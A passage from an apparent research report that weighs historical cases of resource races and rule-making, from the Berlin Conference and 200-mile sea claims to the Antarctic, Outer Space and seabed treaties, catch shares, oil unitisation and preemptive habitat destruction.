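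Afrolegends' *The Berlin Conference 1884* (2017) reprints a shortened version of Article 34, which required a state that took new territory or assumed a protectorate to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Article 35, the rule of effective occupation, required a state that occupied land to maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade.

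Both articles applied only to the coasts. In UK Parliament's *General Act of the Conference at Berlin*, the treaty's full title refers to rules for "future Occupation on the Coasts of the African Continent". According to the encyclopedia entry *Berlin Conference*, Britain wanted a narrow rule because it feared for its own claims if other states could demand effective occupation everywhere. Britain also made sure that Article 35 did not cover protectorates.

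The rule's restriction to the coasts mattered because less land remained to be claimed there than inland. Paine and colleagues measured historical maps and found that by 1887 Europeans had claimed 56% of the land within 300 kilometres of the sea but 22% of the land farther inland. Without Leopold's Congo Free State, the inland figure was 14%.

European powers often claimed inland territory without showing that they occupied it, as Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes. They relied heavily on treaties with African rulers. Paine and colleagues explain that a power with a recognised treaty could claim everything within the ruler's domain, so every government had reason to send agents to collect signatures before its rivals did, and to find out how far each domain extended. Older political frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly shaped 66 of the continent's 107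 colonial borders. Half of these borders first appeared in 1891 or later, and half took their final shape in 1908 or later.

The principle of effective occupation still had some influence beyond the coast. In 1887 Britain rejected Portugal's claim to the land between Angola and Mozambique, arguing that Portugal did not occupy it, and in 1890 it issued an ultimatum that forced the Portuguese to withdraw. Britain had resisted a broad occupation rule in Berlin but found the principle useful against a weaker state.

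Occupying a place first did not always secure it. In 1898 a French party of about 150 men under Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, after a two-year journey to establish a French claim. A much larger British-led force arrived with gunboats about two months later, and France withdrew. The second link, that the first taker keeps what it takes, held in Africa only when the claimant could defend the territory or when stronger rivals chose to recognise the claim.

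The third link fits Africa worst, because negotiators did not run out of time. They reached agreement in under fifteen weeks, while most of the interior was still unclaimed, and used it to make claiming more orderly rather than to prevent it. At least one participant, Leopold, wanted territory more than mutual restraint, and a longer conference would not have changed his mind. Britain, by contrast, seems to have been content with trade and influence in much of Africa until others began to take land. Belgium, Germany and Italy were all newcomers to empire, according to a lecture at Gresham College. A few governments that wanted territory were enough to end the restraint of the rest.

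Africa already belonged to the people who lived there, and Europeans took it from them by force. A model that counts only the racers' payoffs therefore leaves out most of the harm. In the Congo Free State, Leopold's agents enforced rubber quotas by taking hostages and killing people. African resistance could also defeat a claim, as when Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. The tools that mattered most in the scramble made it easier to conquer people, which a state that wants a seabed deposit or a lunar crater does not need to do.

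### The enclosure of the sea

The seabed is a closer parallel because nobody lived there. Until the mid-twentieth century, most maritime powers held that a coastal state controlled only a belt of water, typically three nautical miles wide. Ships of any nation could sail and fish beyond it.

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman claimed for the United States the resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. The White House's *President Truman's Proclamations on U. S. Policy Concerning Natural Resources* (1945) explains that experts believed the shelf held oil and other minerals, and that technological progress had made them usable or soon would. Two years later, drillers off Louisiana completed the first productive oil well out of sight of land. This case supports the first step of the argument unusually well, because a government claimed a resource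 just as it came within reach and gave that as a reason.

Truman (1945) also appealed to geography, arguing that the shelf was an extension of the land, that oil deposits often ran from the shore out under the sea, and that nobody could work them without cooperation from the coast. Tran (2021) notes that the federal government and some coastal states disagreed over who controlled offshore resources, so Washington may not have been thinking only of foreign rivals.

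A list by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) includes an Argentine decree from January 1944, although *Truman proclamations* (Dunlap, 2021) calls Truman's claim the first unilateral claim of its kind. According to the same list, other states soon followed Truman: Mexico issued its own proclamation a month later, Argentina issued a further decree in October 1946, and Chile and Peru issued decrees in mid-1947.

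Some states claimed much more than Truman, who had left the water above the continental shelf open to all. Chile and Peru have narrow shelves and rich fisheries, so claiming only the shelf would have gained them little. They claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, and Ecuador joined them in 1952. The United States rejected these claims, and for years afterwards Ecuador and Peru seized American tuna boats.

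Diplomats tried to agree on how much of the sea and seabed states could claim, but they made the matter harder to settle. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf let a coastal state claim the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as exploitation was possible, so a state's rights expanded as drilling equipment improved. Conferences in 1958 and 1960 also failed to agree on how far from shore states could claim the water. The 1960 conference fell one vote short of adopting a compromise that would have given each coastal state a six-mile territorial sea and a further six miles for fishing.

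### The cod wars

Iceland depended largely on fishing and did not wait for a third conference to extend its fishing limit. It extended the limit four times, and each extension led to a dispute with Britain, whose trawlers had fished those waters for generations.

| Year | Iceland's new limit | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 4 nautical miles | British trawler owners kept Icelandic fish out of their ports | Britain gave way in 1956 |
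| 1958 | 12 nautical miles | British warships escorted the trawlers | Britain accepted the limit in 1961 |
| 1972 | 50 nautical miles | Icelandic patrol boats cut trawl wires, and British warships returned | Britain agreed to limit its catch in 1973 |
| 1975 | 200 nautical miles | Patrol boats and frigates rammed each other | Britain gave way in 1976 |

These disputes look like the game of chicken. Britain had the stronger navy, but Iceland had more at stake and threatened to close a NATO base on its soil, which made it easy to believe that Iceland would not back down. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not unilaterally impose its 50-mile limit on Britain, but Iceland, which had refused to take part in the case, claimed 200 miles a year later.

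By the spring of 1977, Britain, Canada, the Soviet Union and the United States had all adopted 200-mile fishing limits. Governments were still negotiating a treaty, in a third conference that ran from 1973 to 1982. The resulting UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal state the right to an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles. The state controls the fish, oil and minerals in its zone, but foreign ships and aircraft may still pass through.

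### Did governance fail at sea?

For most of the 37 years between Truman's 1945 proclamation and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states claimed the resources they wanted and argued about it afterwards. States with long coastlines or scattered islands gained a great deal, as did former empires that had kept remote islands, while landlocked countries gained very little. Extending national control also did not stop overfishing. Canada gained control over most of its Atlantic cod grounds in 1977, but overfishing continued, and in 1992 the government had to close its largest cod fishery.

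Even so, the history looks more like states working out a usable rule through their claims than like a failure to govern. The rule allocates water by geography, regardless of who claimed first. Chile claimed 200 miles in 1947 and Britain did so thirty years later, yet the convention offered both countries zones of the same width. Coastal states gained no extra water by going first, which counts against the second link. The losers were mainly fleets that fished far from home. Even a government that lost access abroad, as Britain did off Iceland, gained a zone at home.

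Early claimants gained influence over the rule. The 200-mile limit came from Latin America, and it survived because so many states had adopted it before negotiations ended. A state that expects to dislike the outcome of a negotiation therefore has a reason to claim early, even if other states don't recognize its claim at first.

The claims also took little effort, since a president could claim a continental shelf by signing a document, without stationing anyone on it. This resembles planting a flag, which in Lueck's analysis would waste less than effective occupation. Because paper claims are easy to adjust later, states could still coordinate long after 1945, and their negotiators eventually did. The process worked partly because every stretch of coastal sea had an obvious candidate for its owner. Without coasts as a guide, states would find it much harder to agree on who should get what.

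### The rush before May 2009

The convention produced one more burst of claims. Where a continental shelf extends beyond 200 nautical miles, the coastal state can establish its outer limit by sending geological evidence to a UN commission. (The deep seabed beyond the national shelves has its own international regime.) States have ten years from joining the convention to submit this evidence, but the members set a common deadline of 13 May 2009 for those that joined early.

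Governments made only 16 submissions between 2001 and the end of 2008. By the deadline the total was about 50, and roughly 30 of those had arrived in the last six weeks. Dozens of other filings contained only preliminary information, which the members had agreed to accept because many poorer states could not finish their surveys in time.

The states hurried to file because of a legal deadline, not a sudden advance in deep-water technology. They were not racing to be first either. Under the convention, a coastal state's rights over its shelf do not depend on occupying it or proclaiming a claim, and the commission does not award disputed seabed to whoever files first. A cluster of claims is therefore poor evidence of a technological race until someone has checked for a legal deadline. Researchers can also look for the effect of deadlines in larger datasets.

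### Russia's fifty-fold growth

In a Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse use Russia to show how a temporary technological lead can become a lasting one. They write that Russia's territory grew fifty-fold as it went from a modest regional state in the mid-1500s to an empire by 1900, "partly owing to" better military technology. They argue that modern Russia is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited, and that whoever grabs resources in space first could gain far more.

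The figure appears wrong for the dates given. The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997) measured the area of large states from historical maps.

| Year | Russia's area (million square kilometres) | Growth from then to 1895 |
|---|---|---|
| 1425 | 0.43 | 53-fold |
| 1505 | 2.5 | 9-fold |
| 1584 | 5.1 | 4.5-fold |
| 1689 | 14.0 | 1.6-fold |
| 1895 | 22.8 | n/a |

Russia grew between 4.5-fold and nine-fold from the mid-1500s. The increase is fifty-fold only if one counts from the early 1400s, when Muscovy was one principality among several. Much of Muscovy's early growth had little to do with superior weapons. According to the Country Studies history of Russia, it expanded westward under Ivan III (1462–1505) through the defection of neighbouring princes, border skirmishes and a long, inconclusive war with Lithuania.

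Military technology explains some of the later growth. Russian artillery and mines helped take the Tatar city of Kazan in 1552, and firearms helped small bands of Cossacks subdue the peoples of Siberia. About half the land Russia gained between 1584 and 1895 came in the first century of that period, mostly in Siberia. But Russia did not have a general military lead. In 1571 a Crimean army burned Moscow, and Ivan IV later lost land to Sweden and Poland, as TheCollector's *How Russia Became the World’s Biggest Country* recounts. Russia expanded most easily where its neighbours were weak or few. The Golden Horde, the Mongol successor state that had once dominated Muscovy, had shrunk from about 6 million square kilometres in 1310 to perhaps 1.3 million by 1500, before Russia took Kazan.

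Russia's slow expansion also weakens the comparison. Of the large states Taagepera measured, Russia took the longest to grow from 20% to 80% of its maximum stable size, at 235 years. A state that expands for that long is not exploiting a brief lead before rivals catch up. If anything, Russia shows that a state can acquire a vast territory without a sudden technological advance.

The land also may not have made Russia powerful. Taagepera thought that most of its huge area was almost uninhabitable polar land that added little to its power. This probably understates Siberia's value. The Cossacks went there for furs, but its oil and gas became a major source of Soviet and Russian income in the second half of the twentieth century. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that the benefits of a claim can last a long time, since land taken for one purpose can become valuable for another centuries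 later. A government that treats a remote resource as worthless when it negotiates the rules may give up something that later proves valuable.

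## Historical cases in which rules came before exploitation

Governments agreed on rules for Antarctic minerals, the Moon and the deep seabed before anyone had mined them for profit. These cases count against the idea that states claim whatever they can reach, unless the resources were so hard to use that states lost nothing by holding back.

### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

In Antarctica the rules came before mining but after states had claimed territory. By the mid-1940s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom had each claimed part of the continent. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims, but each maintained a "basis of claim", meaning grounds for making its own, according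 to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*.

Scientific cooperation led to the Antarctic Treaty. During the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, twelve countries worked in Antarctica on the understanding that their stations would not affect any country's territorial claim. Soviet scientists built bases in the sector claimed by Australia and showed no sign of leaving. In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty, and all twelve signed it on 1 December 1959.

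Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) preserves each state's existing legal position on territorial claims. A state that signs does not renounce its claim, give up its grounds for a future claim or recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Argentina could therefore tell its citizens that it had given up no territory, and the Soviet Union could tell its own that it had not recognised Argentina's claim. Julio Escudero, one of the Chileans who signed the treaty, had already proposed a similar standstill on claims in 1948, after the United States suggested that the claimants govern Antarctica jointly.

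Article IV also changes what a state gains by building a base. Suppose a station costs 2, produces science worth 1 and strengthens its owner's claim by an amount worth 3. Building it brings a net gain of 2 without the treaty, but a net loss of 1 if the station can no longer support a claim, so a state builds only where the science justifies the cost. This works only as long as states expect the treaty to last. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first baby known to have been born in Antarctica. The birth could not support Argentina's claim under Article IV, but it might have helped if the treaty ever collapsed.

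The negotiators also made it hard to cheat, which gave each country the kind of reassurance that helps in a stag hunt. Each of the twelve countries may send inspectors to any station or fly over it at any time, and must announce its expeditions in advance. The treaty took effect only when all twelve had ratified it, so no claimant was bound before its rivals were. Argentina, Australia and Chile ratified last, all on 23 June 1961.

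The treaty's inspection system is strong evidence against Rabitz's theory, which predicts that early rules will be weak. But the treaty left out mining. Including it would have forced the negotiators to decide who owned the minerals.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Mining in Antarctica became a more pressing issue after the 1973 oil shock. In 1977 the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed not to explore for minerals while they worked on rules. They finished a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but it needed the support of every state that claimed territory there. In 1989, a few months after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska alarmed the public, Australia and France refused to sign, and the convention never took effect.

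Its replacement, an environmental protocol signed in Madrid in 1991, has banned all mineral activity except scientific research since it took effect in 1998.

The Madrid Protocol's ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, though people often assume it ends in 2048. Until then, the parties with voting rights can change it only unanimously. From 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any one of them can call a conference to review it. To lift the ban, the conference would need a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991. Three-quarters of the current voting parties, including all 26 of those states, would then have to ratify the change, and binding rules for mining would have to be in force.

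If an amendment adopted by a review conference has not taken effect within three years, any party can withdraw with two years' notice. A state using this route could lawfully start mining in about 2053 at the earliest. The 1959 treaty has had a similar provision available since 1991, but no member has called for a review.

### Why two rivals gave up the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Less than ten years later, on 27 January 1967, it signed the Outer Space Treaty with the United States and Britain. Article II bars any state from acquiring territory in space by claiming, using or occupying it. A state that builds a permanent base on the Moon therefore gains no title to the ground beneath it.

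The state still owns the base itself. Other states have a right to go anywhere on the Moon, but they must show due regard for what is already there. They can visit stations there if they give reasonable notice and let others visit theirs in return. This is weaker than the right to inspect an Antarctic station at any time.

The treaty also leaves open who owns resources once someone has dug them up. According to GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?*, some governments think extracted resources belong to all of mankind, so every state should benefit from them. Others have passed laws that let their companies own and sell what they extract. The United States did so first, in 2015, and has since promoted this interpretation through the Artemis Accords.

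Agreement was easier because neither side knew who would reach the Moon first. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the United States was spending heavily to overtake it. Each could prefer that nobody own the Moon to the risk that its rival would. Both also wanted their satellites to pass freely over other countries, which would have been harder if states could own parts of space.

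The negotiators also had earlier proposals and resolutions to build on. In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed applying the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding ban on national appropriation in 1961 and repeated it in 1963, in almost the same words as the later Article II. The two governments submitted draft treaties in June 1966 and took only about six months to agree on a text. This fits Rabitz's account of how early rules become locked in, though here the early rule was strict about ownership.

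American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in July 1969, and Congress declared later that year that the flag was not a claim to territory. By then the United States had won the race to land people there and could have regretted giving up the right to claim territory. It kept its promise, but nobody had found anything on the Moon valuable enough to justify breaking it.

### The Moon Agreement

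The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further and addressed who benefits from lunar resources. It declares them the common heritage of mankind and rules out ownership of resources still in the ground. Its members promise to set up an international regime for mining when exploitation "is about to become feasible". The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for states that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

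The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984, but it has never had more than 18 parties, and Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. The United States, Russia and China never joined. France and India signed but did not ratify. In the United States, campaigners for space settlement lobbied the Senate against it because they feared it would discourage private investment.

The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement both ban national ownership of the Moon, so that ban cannot explain why the major powers joined only the first. They probably stayed out of the Moon Agreement because it called for sharing mining income without specifying how much. It also postponed negotiating the terms until mining was about to begin, when the country likely to gain most would be easier to identify and have less reason to share.

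### Pardo and the deep seabed

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, argued in a speech that fast technological change would lead to a race to claim resources. He predicted a "competitive scramble" for the ocean floor that would surpass the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia (UN General Assembly, *Examination of the question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes*, 1967). He wanted governments to consider international control before events became irreversible. A member of the US Congress had already objected to Malta's proposal, asking "why the rush?"

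Pardo thought there was good reason to rush. The seabed resource at stake was manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. He cited estimates by the mining engineer John Mero that the Pacific nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Mero thought companies could mine and process the nodules for about $28.50 a ton and recover metals worth $40 to $100. Pardo also warned that the United States, relying on the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, was already leasing deep tracts well beyond its territorial waters.

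Senator Claiborne Pell, who spoke for the United States in a UN General Assembly debate (1970), also said he had long been concerned that advancing technology would soon bring conflict to the ocean floor. In December 1970 the Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, with no state voting against.

Agreeing on the details took much longer. *Fluctibus haud aequis* reports that preliminary talks, in which dozens of governments proposed draft treaties, lasted six years before the third UN sea conference began in 1973. The conference adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea on 30 April 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. President Ronald Reagan pointed out in a statement that the states voting against or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's gross national product (Reagan Library, 1982).

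Reagan accepted most of the convention but refused to sign it because of its rules on deep-sea mining. He objected that the rules would discourage mining and not guarantee qualified companies access to the seabed. He also objected that they would force companies to hand over technology, give the United States too little say in decisions and allow other states to impose amendments on it. Tommy Koh, the president of the conference, explained the refusal differently in Multinational Monitor (1982). He thought the administration's ideological conservatives, who believed the United States could look after its interests without the UN, had defeated its pragmatic ones.

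More time alone would not have removed these objections, because the industrial states wanted different terms. After four years of informal talks, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) changed how the mining rules applied. It ended compulsory technology transfer and production limits, and gave the large economies more power to block decisions. Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, judged that it substantially amended the mining regime and so removed the obstacle for the main industrial powers. Most of them then joined, but the United States still has not.

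### How the Seabed Authority shares out the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took effect on 16 November 1994 and created the International Seabed Authority, which controls seabed mining beyond national limits. A company needs a government sponsor and a contract from the Authority. An exploration contract lasts 15 years, and the Authority can extend it by up to five years at a time if mining is not yet economically justified. A contractor can therefore keep its exploration rights without starting a mine that would lose money.

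The rules also protect latecomers. A company applying for an exploration area must normally survey enough seabed for two mines. The Authority lets the company explore one half and reserves the other, either for its own use or for developing countries. Since the company does not know which half it will get, it has a reason to include valuable seabed in both. The reserved half works much like the latecomer's guaranteed share in the models.

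Even under the common heritage principle, a company could gain an advantage by investing before the rules were in force. Under the 1994 agreement, certain companies that had explored before the convention took effect could automatically meet the financial and technical requirements. Their government had to certify that they had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, including at least 10% on the area they wanted.

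### The High Seas Treaty

Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty in 2023, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers wildlife in the waters and seabed beyond national limits. Its members can create marine protected areas, and they must assess activities that might seriously harm the environment. Companies use genetic material from these areas to develop medicines, cosmetics and industrial enzymes. Under the treaty, no state may claim sovereignty over this material, and those who use it must share the benefits. The treaty leaves mining to the Seabed Authority and most fishing to existing organisations.

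Governments adopted the treaty after exploitation had begun. Ships had fished the high seas for centuries, and companies had long been patenting genes from marine organisms, including deep-sea ones. The treaty applies to new uses of samples collected before it took effect, unless a member opts out when it joins. This reduces the advantage of collecting samples early, but it does not undo existing patents.

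### How long the treaties took

In the table, a resource counts as reached when people or machines first got to it or collected some of it, even at a loss. The first proposal is when a government or the UN first formally raised the subject, except for Antarctic minerals, where it is when governments first discussed the subject informally.

| Rules | Resource reached | First proposal | Signed | In force | Years from proposal to force | First commercial extraction |
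|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | About 1820, by sealers | 1948 | 1959 | 1961 | 13 | Seals, about 1820 |
| Antarctic mining ban | By 1908, coal samples collected by explorers | 1970 | 1991 | 1998 | 28 | None |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1959, first probe on the Moon | 1960 | 1967 | 1967 | 7 | None on the Moon |
| Moon Agreement | 1959, first probe on the Moon | 1970 | 1979 | 1984 | 14 | None |
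| Deep seabed regime | 1870s, nodules dredged up by a scientific expedition | 1967 | 1982 | 1994 | 27 | None |
| High Seas Treaty | Centuries ago, by fishing fleets | 2004 | 2023 | 2026 | 22 | Fish, centuries ago; genes, before 2023 |

The space negotiations were the quickest, even though rockets were improving faster than mining equipment, which is evidence against the idea that fast technological change prevents agreement. The length of the talks seems to depend more on how much the negotiators had to divide. The Outer Space Treaty banned ownership and left the division of resources for later, whereas the seabed negotiators had to design an organisation, allocate mining rights and decide who would control the money. Six treaties are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as they borrowed from one another.

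The seabed case still supports the third link, that agreeing on rules can take longer than reaching the resource. Pardo expected large-scale commercial mining to be possible within ten years, by 1977. Governments signed the convention in 1982, and it took effect in 1994. If Pardo's forecast had been right, companies could have been mining long before the Authority existed. The negotiators succeeded partly because the technology and the market developed far more slowly than he expected.

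### Was there anything worth taking?

A sceptic could say that all these rules held because breaking them would not have been profitable. Reagan admitted in 1982 that demand did not justify mining the deep seabed and that nobody knew when it would. Antarctica's minerals are in one of the most expensive places on Earth to work, and working on the Moon would cost even more. As 80,000 Hours suggested, states may give up far-off resources for little in return.

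Low value today does not fully explain why no state claimed the Moon or the deep ocean floor. A claim on paper is easy to make, and governments have often made one long before they could profit from it. Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica without any prospect of a profitable mine, and Truman claimed the US continental shelf before most of its oil was within reach. If a small chance of future wealth justified those claims, it should also have justified a claim to the Moon. Either the rules discouraged such claims, or governments expected other states to reject them and so make them worthless.

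Expectations were also high at the time. In June 1982 Multinational Monitor listed six mining consortia that were exploring the deep seabed, and companies don't usually spend heavily on deposits they think will never be worth mining. The states that supported the 1970 declaration had heard Pardo's enormous estimates, but were still willing to renounce ownership of resources that many people thought valuable. They disagreed mainly about the terms on which companies would mine them.

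Telling the explanations apart requires a resource that became valuable after states had agreed on rules for it, and a state that could take it without much fear of punishment. If the state broke the rules once this became profitable, the sceptic would be right about that case. If it kept them despite a significant loss to itself, the rules or the relationships behind them must have mattered. Comparing two equally valuable resources, one with rules and one without, would also help.

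Antarctic minerals are a partial example of states agreeing on rules before exploitation began. The 1973 oil shock raised the minerals' expected value, yet Antarctic Treaty members held back and later banned mining. But Antarctic oil probably remained unprofitable even at the higher price, so the case is weaker evidence that states will forgo a resource worth extracting.

The geostationary orbit was already valuable in 1976, when eight equatorial states claimed the parts of it above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same point on Earth, and communications companies were making money there. Other states rejected the claims, and the ban on ownership survived. But the claimants could not occupy the orbit, and the spacefaring states gave up nothing by keeping the ban, because they were free to use the orbit without owning it.

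In 1980 the United States passed a law that let it license its own companies to mine the seabed outside the UN system. Goldie's *The Common Heritage Of Mankind* lists Australia, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria among the friendly countries that demanded the United States not go ahead. No company mined under the law. Protests may have made investors nervous about their title to the minerals, but weak metal markets would probably have stopped them anyway. The disputes since 2021 are a better test of whether protests deter mining, because some companies and governments again think it could be profitable.

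The limit on catching krill, a small shrimp-like animal, in the seas around Antarctica comes closest to a costly rule that has held. Krill fishing had already begun when members of the Antarctic Treaty signed a convention on marine life in 1980, so the rules did not come before exploitation. In 2025 fishing fleets reached the 620,000-tonne limit in the main fishing area for the first time, and the fishery closed early, although the boats could have kept fishing at a profit. The sacrifice was modest, since the limit is about 1% of the estimated stock and the fleets could return the following season. Even so, the members had failed the year before to renew a measure that spread the catch across the area.

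## Statistical evidence from fisheries, oil fields and territorial disputes

There are far more fishing seasons, oil fields and plots of forest than colonial scrambles or treaties, so researchers can compare people who had a reason to hurry with similar people who did not. None of the studies below compares faster with slower technological change, so they can test parts of the theory but cannot measure how much rapid change intensifies a race.

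### Taking the reward away from speed

By the early 1990s the commercial halibut season off much of Alaska had shrunk to two or three days a year. Regulators capped the fleet's total catch but did not divide it, so each crew had to land its fish before other crews used up the total. In 1995 they gave each boat owner a fixed share of the total. Crews could then fish when they chose, and the season grew to about eight months.

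One fishery could be an exception, but *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) tested the effect in 39 American fisheries that had adopted shares of this kind. The study matched each one to a similar fishery without shares and compared the two before and after the change. For example, if the season grew from two months to six in a fishery with shares, and from two to three in its match, the study would attribute three of the four extra months to the shares.

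*Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach and colleagues, finds that catch shares lengthened fishing seasons on average, but the effect varied. Some fisheries showed no clear change because earlier regulations had already spread out the fishing. In a few, the season became significantly shorter. These tended to involve lower-value fish in places where boats catch several species, perhaps because crews with guaranteed shares plan the year around their most valuable catch.

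This is good evidence that people race because the rules reward speed, and that many slow down when the reward disappears. It also suggests that limiting total use is a poor substitute for dividing the resource. Birkenbach and colleagues point out that a cap on the whole fleet's catch leaves the incentive to race in place and can even strengthen it. The krill fleets that reached their limit in 2025 fish under such a shared cap.

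But American regulators could hand out the shares and punish anyone who exceeded them. States would have to agree on the shares among themselves, which can be hard, as oil producers have shown.

### Oil owners who would all gain from a deal

Under the American rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever pumps it, even if it has flowed from beneath a neighbour's land. When several owners sit above one reservoir, each has a reason to drill extra wells and pump fast. Fast pumping lowers the pressure that pushes oil to the surface, so more of it stays in the ground. The owners could avoid this through unitisation, in which one company runs the whole field and the owners share the proceeds.

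*Oil Field Unitization* (Wiggins and Libecap, 1985) examines why owners so often failed to agree to run a field as a single unit. In seven Texas fields it covers, owners took four to nine years to agree. The main obstacle was dividing the proceeds. Each owner knew more about its own tract than its neighbours did, and could not easily convince them of the tract's value.

Such a disagreement can block a deal. Suppose a field would yield 100 units of oil under a single operator and 80 if two owners raced. One owner expects to get 70% of the oil in a race, and the other expects 60%. That is 56 and 48 units, which add up to 104. No division of 100 units can give both owners what they expect from racing, even though a single operator would produce 20 more units.

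Wiggins and Libecap found that agreement was easier very early, before drilling had shown which tracts were best, or very late, when everyone knew. By then, much of the waste had already happened. Their companion study found that in 1975, 82% of Wyoming's oil came from fields under unified management, compared with 38% of Oklahoma's and 20% of Texas's. Much of Wyoming's oil lay under federal land, where the government encouraged companies to agree to unified management before they explored. Oklahoma let a large majority of owners bind the rest, while Texas let any owner stay out.

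Governments negotiating over the Moon or the seabed are in much the same position as the Texans, because no majority can bind a state that refuses to sign. The oil fields are strong evidence that talks can take years even when every party would gain and courts will enforce the result. They also support MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice to settle shares before anyone knows who will win. It is less clear how much early talks helped in Wyoming, because companies there also had a powerful landlord pressing them to agree.

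### When talk of a rule starts a rush

One drawback of early talks is that everyone learns a rule is coming, and people who expect to lose access to something may take it while they still can.

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) examines this among forest owners in North Carolina. The endangered red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Once a colony settled on private land, federal law barred the owner from damaging its habitat. At mid-1990s prices, protecting one colony meant giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000. Owners without woodpeckers could legally cut their trees before any birds arrived.

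Suppose an owner's timber is worth 100 if it matures and 90 if the owner cuts it early. If woodpeckers arrive before the timber matures and officials find them, restrictions on cutting leave the owner with 20 from uses such as quail hunting. Cutting early costs the owner 10, while waiting risks losing 80, so cutting early has the higher expected value if the chance of restrictions exceeds 12.5%.

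Lueck and Michael could not observe what owners believed about this chance, so they used the number of nearby colonies instead. Their data covered 1,199 private plots that government foresters surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They compared plots that had many colonies nearby with plots that had few, controlling for the trees' age, species and value, site quality and the type of owner. The table gives their estimates of the chance that an owner cut a stand between the two surveys.

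| Age of trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28% | 34% |
| 50 years | 44% | 51% |
| 70 years | 61% | 68% |

Having many woodpeckers nearby thus led to roughly one extra harvest for every 15 stands. The underlying estimate is about twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it but can't be ruled out. Counting only colonies within five miles gave a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance. Lueck and Michael suggest that some plots this close to colonies may already have been under restrictions that prevented cutting.

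Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few. Accounting for the timber's value reduced the gap to about two years and made it less certain. A gap this small could reflect large changes by a few owners, since the average would fall by three years if a tenth of them cut at 40 years instead of 70. One owner, Ben Cone, shortened his cycle from 80 years to 40 to protect himself from the birds.

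The plots with the most woodpeckers nearby were concentrated in a few counties, the Sandhills, and owners there may have cut more for some other reason, which weakens this comparison. A study of when owners developed their land avoids part of this problem. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimate that the prospect of restrictions sped up development by about a year on land near Tucson, Arizona, that was potential habitat for an endangered owl. Habitat land also lost value when the government published a map of it, which suggests that buyers took the threat of restrictions seriously.

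People can respond much faster once a rule is formally proposed. After North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount in a few months of 1999, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### The Phoenix Islands closure

*The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) examines whether fishers, who compete for fish that none of them owns, rush to use a resource as landowners do. On 1 January 2015 the Pacific nation of Kiribati closed the waters around the Phoenix Islands, an area about the size of California, to all commercial fishing. The earliest online mention of a full closure that McDermott and colleagues found was from 1 September 2013, so fishers had about 16 months' warning.

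McDermott and colleagues tracked boats by satellite to measure daily fishing from 2012 to 2016. They compared the Phoenix Islands with the waters around Kiribati's two other island chains, where boats caught mostly the same kinds of tuna under similar national rules. Fishing followed almost the same trend in both areas until August 2013, then rose around the Phoenix Islands and stayed level around the other two chains. The gap was statistically significant at the 90% level from late 2013 until the closure.

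Fishing in the area threatened with closure rose by 130% relative to the comparison area. The extra fishing equaled the fishing that the ban prevented in its first year and a half. After the closure, fishing there fell almost to zero.

The identical earlier trends make this better evidence than a simple before-and-after count. But it comes from only one closure, and nobody recorded what the captains expected. Tuna might also have moved towards the Phoenix Islands in 2014. McDermott and colleagues had no direct count of fish, although their result did not change when they allowed for sea temperature, which affects where fish are.

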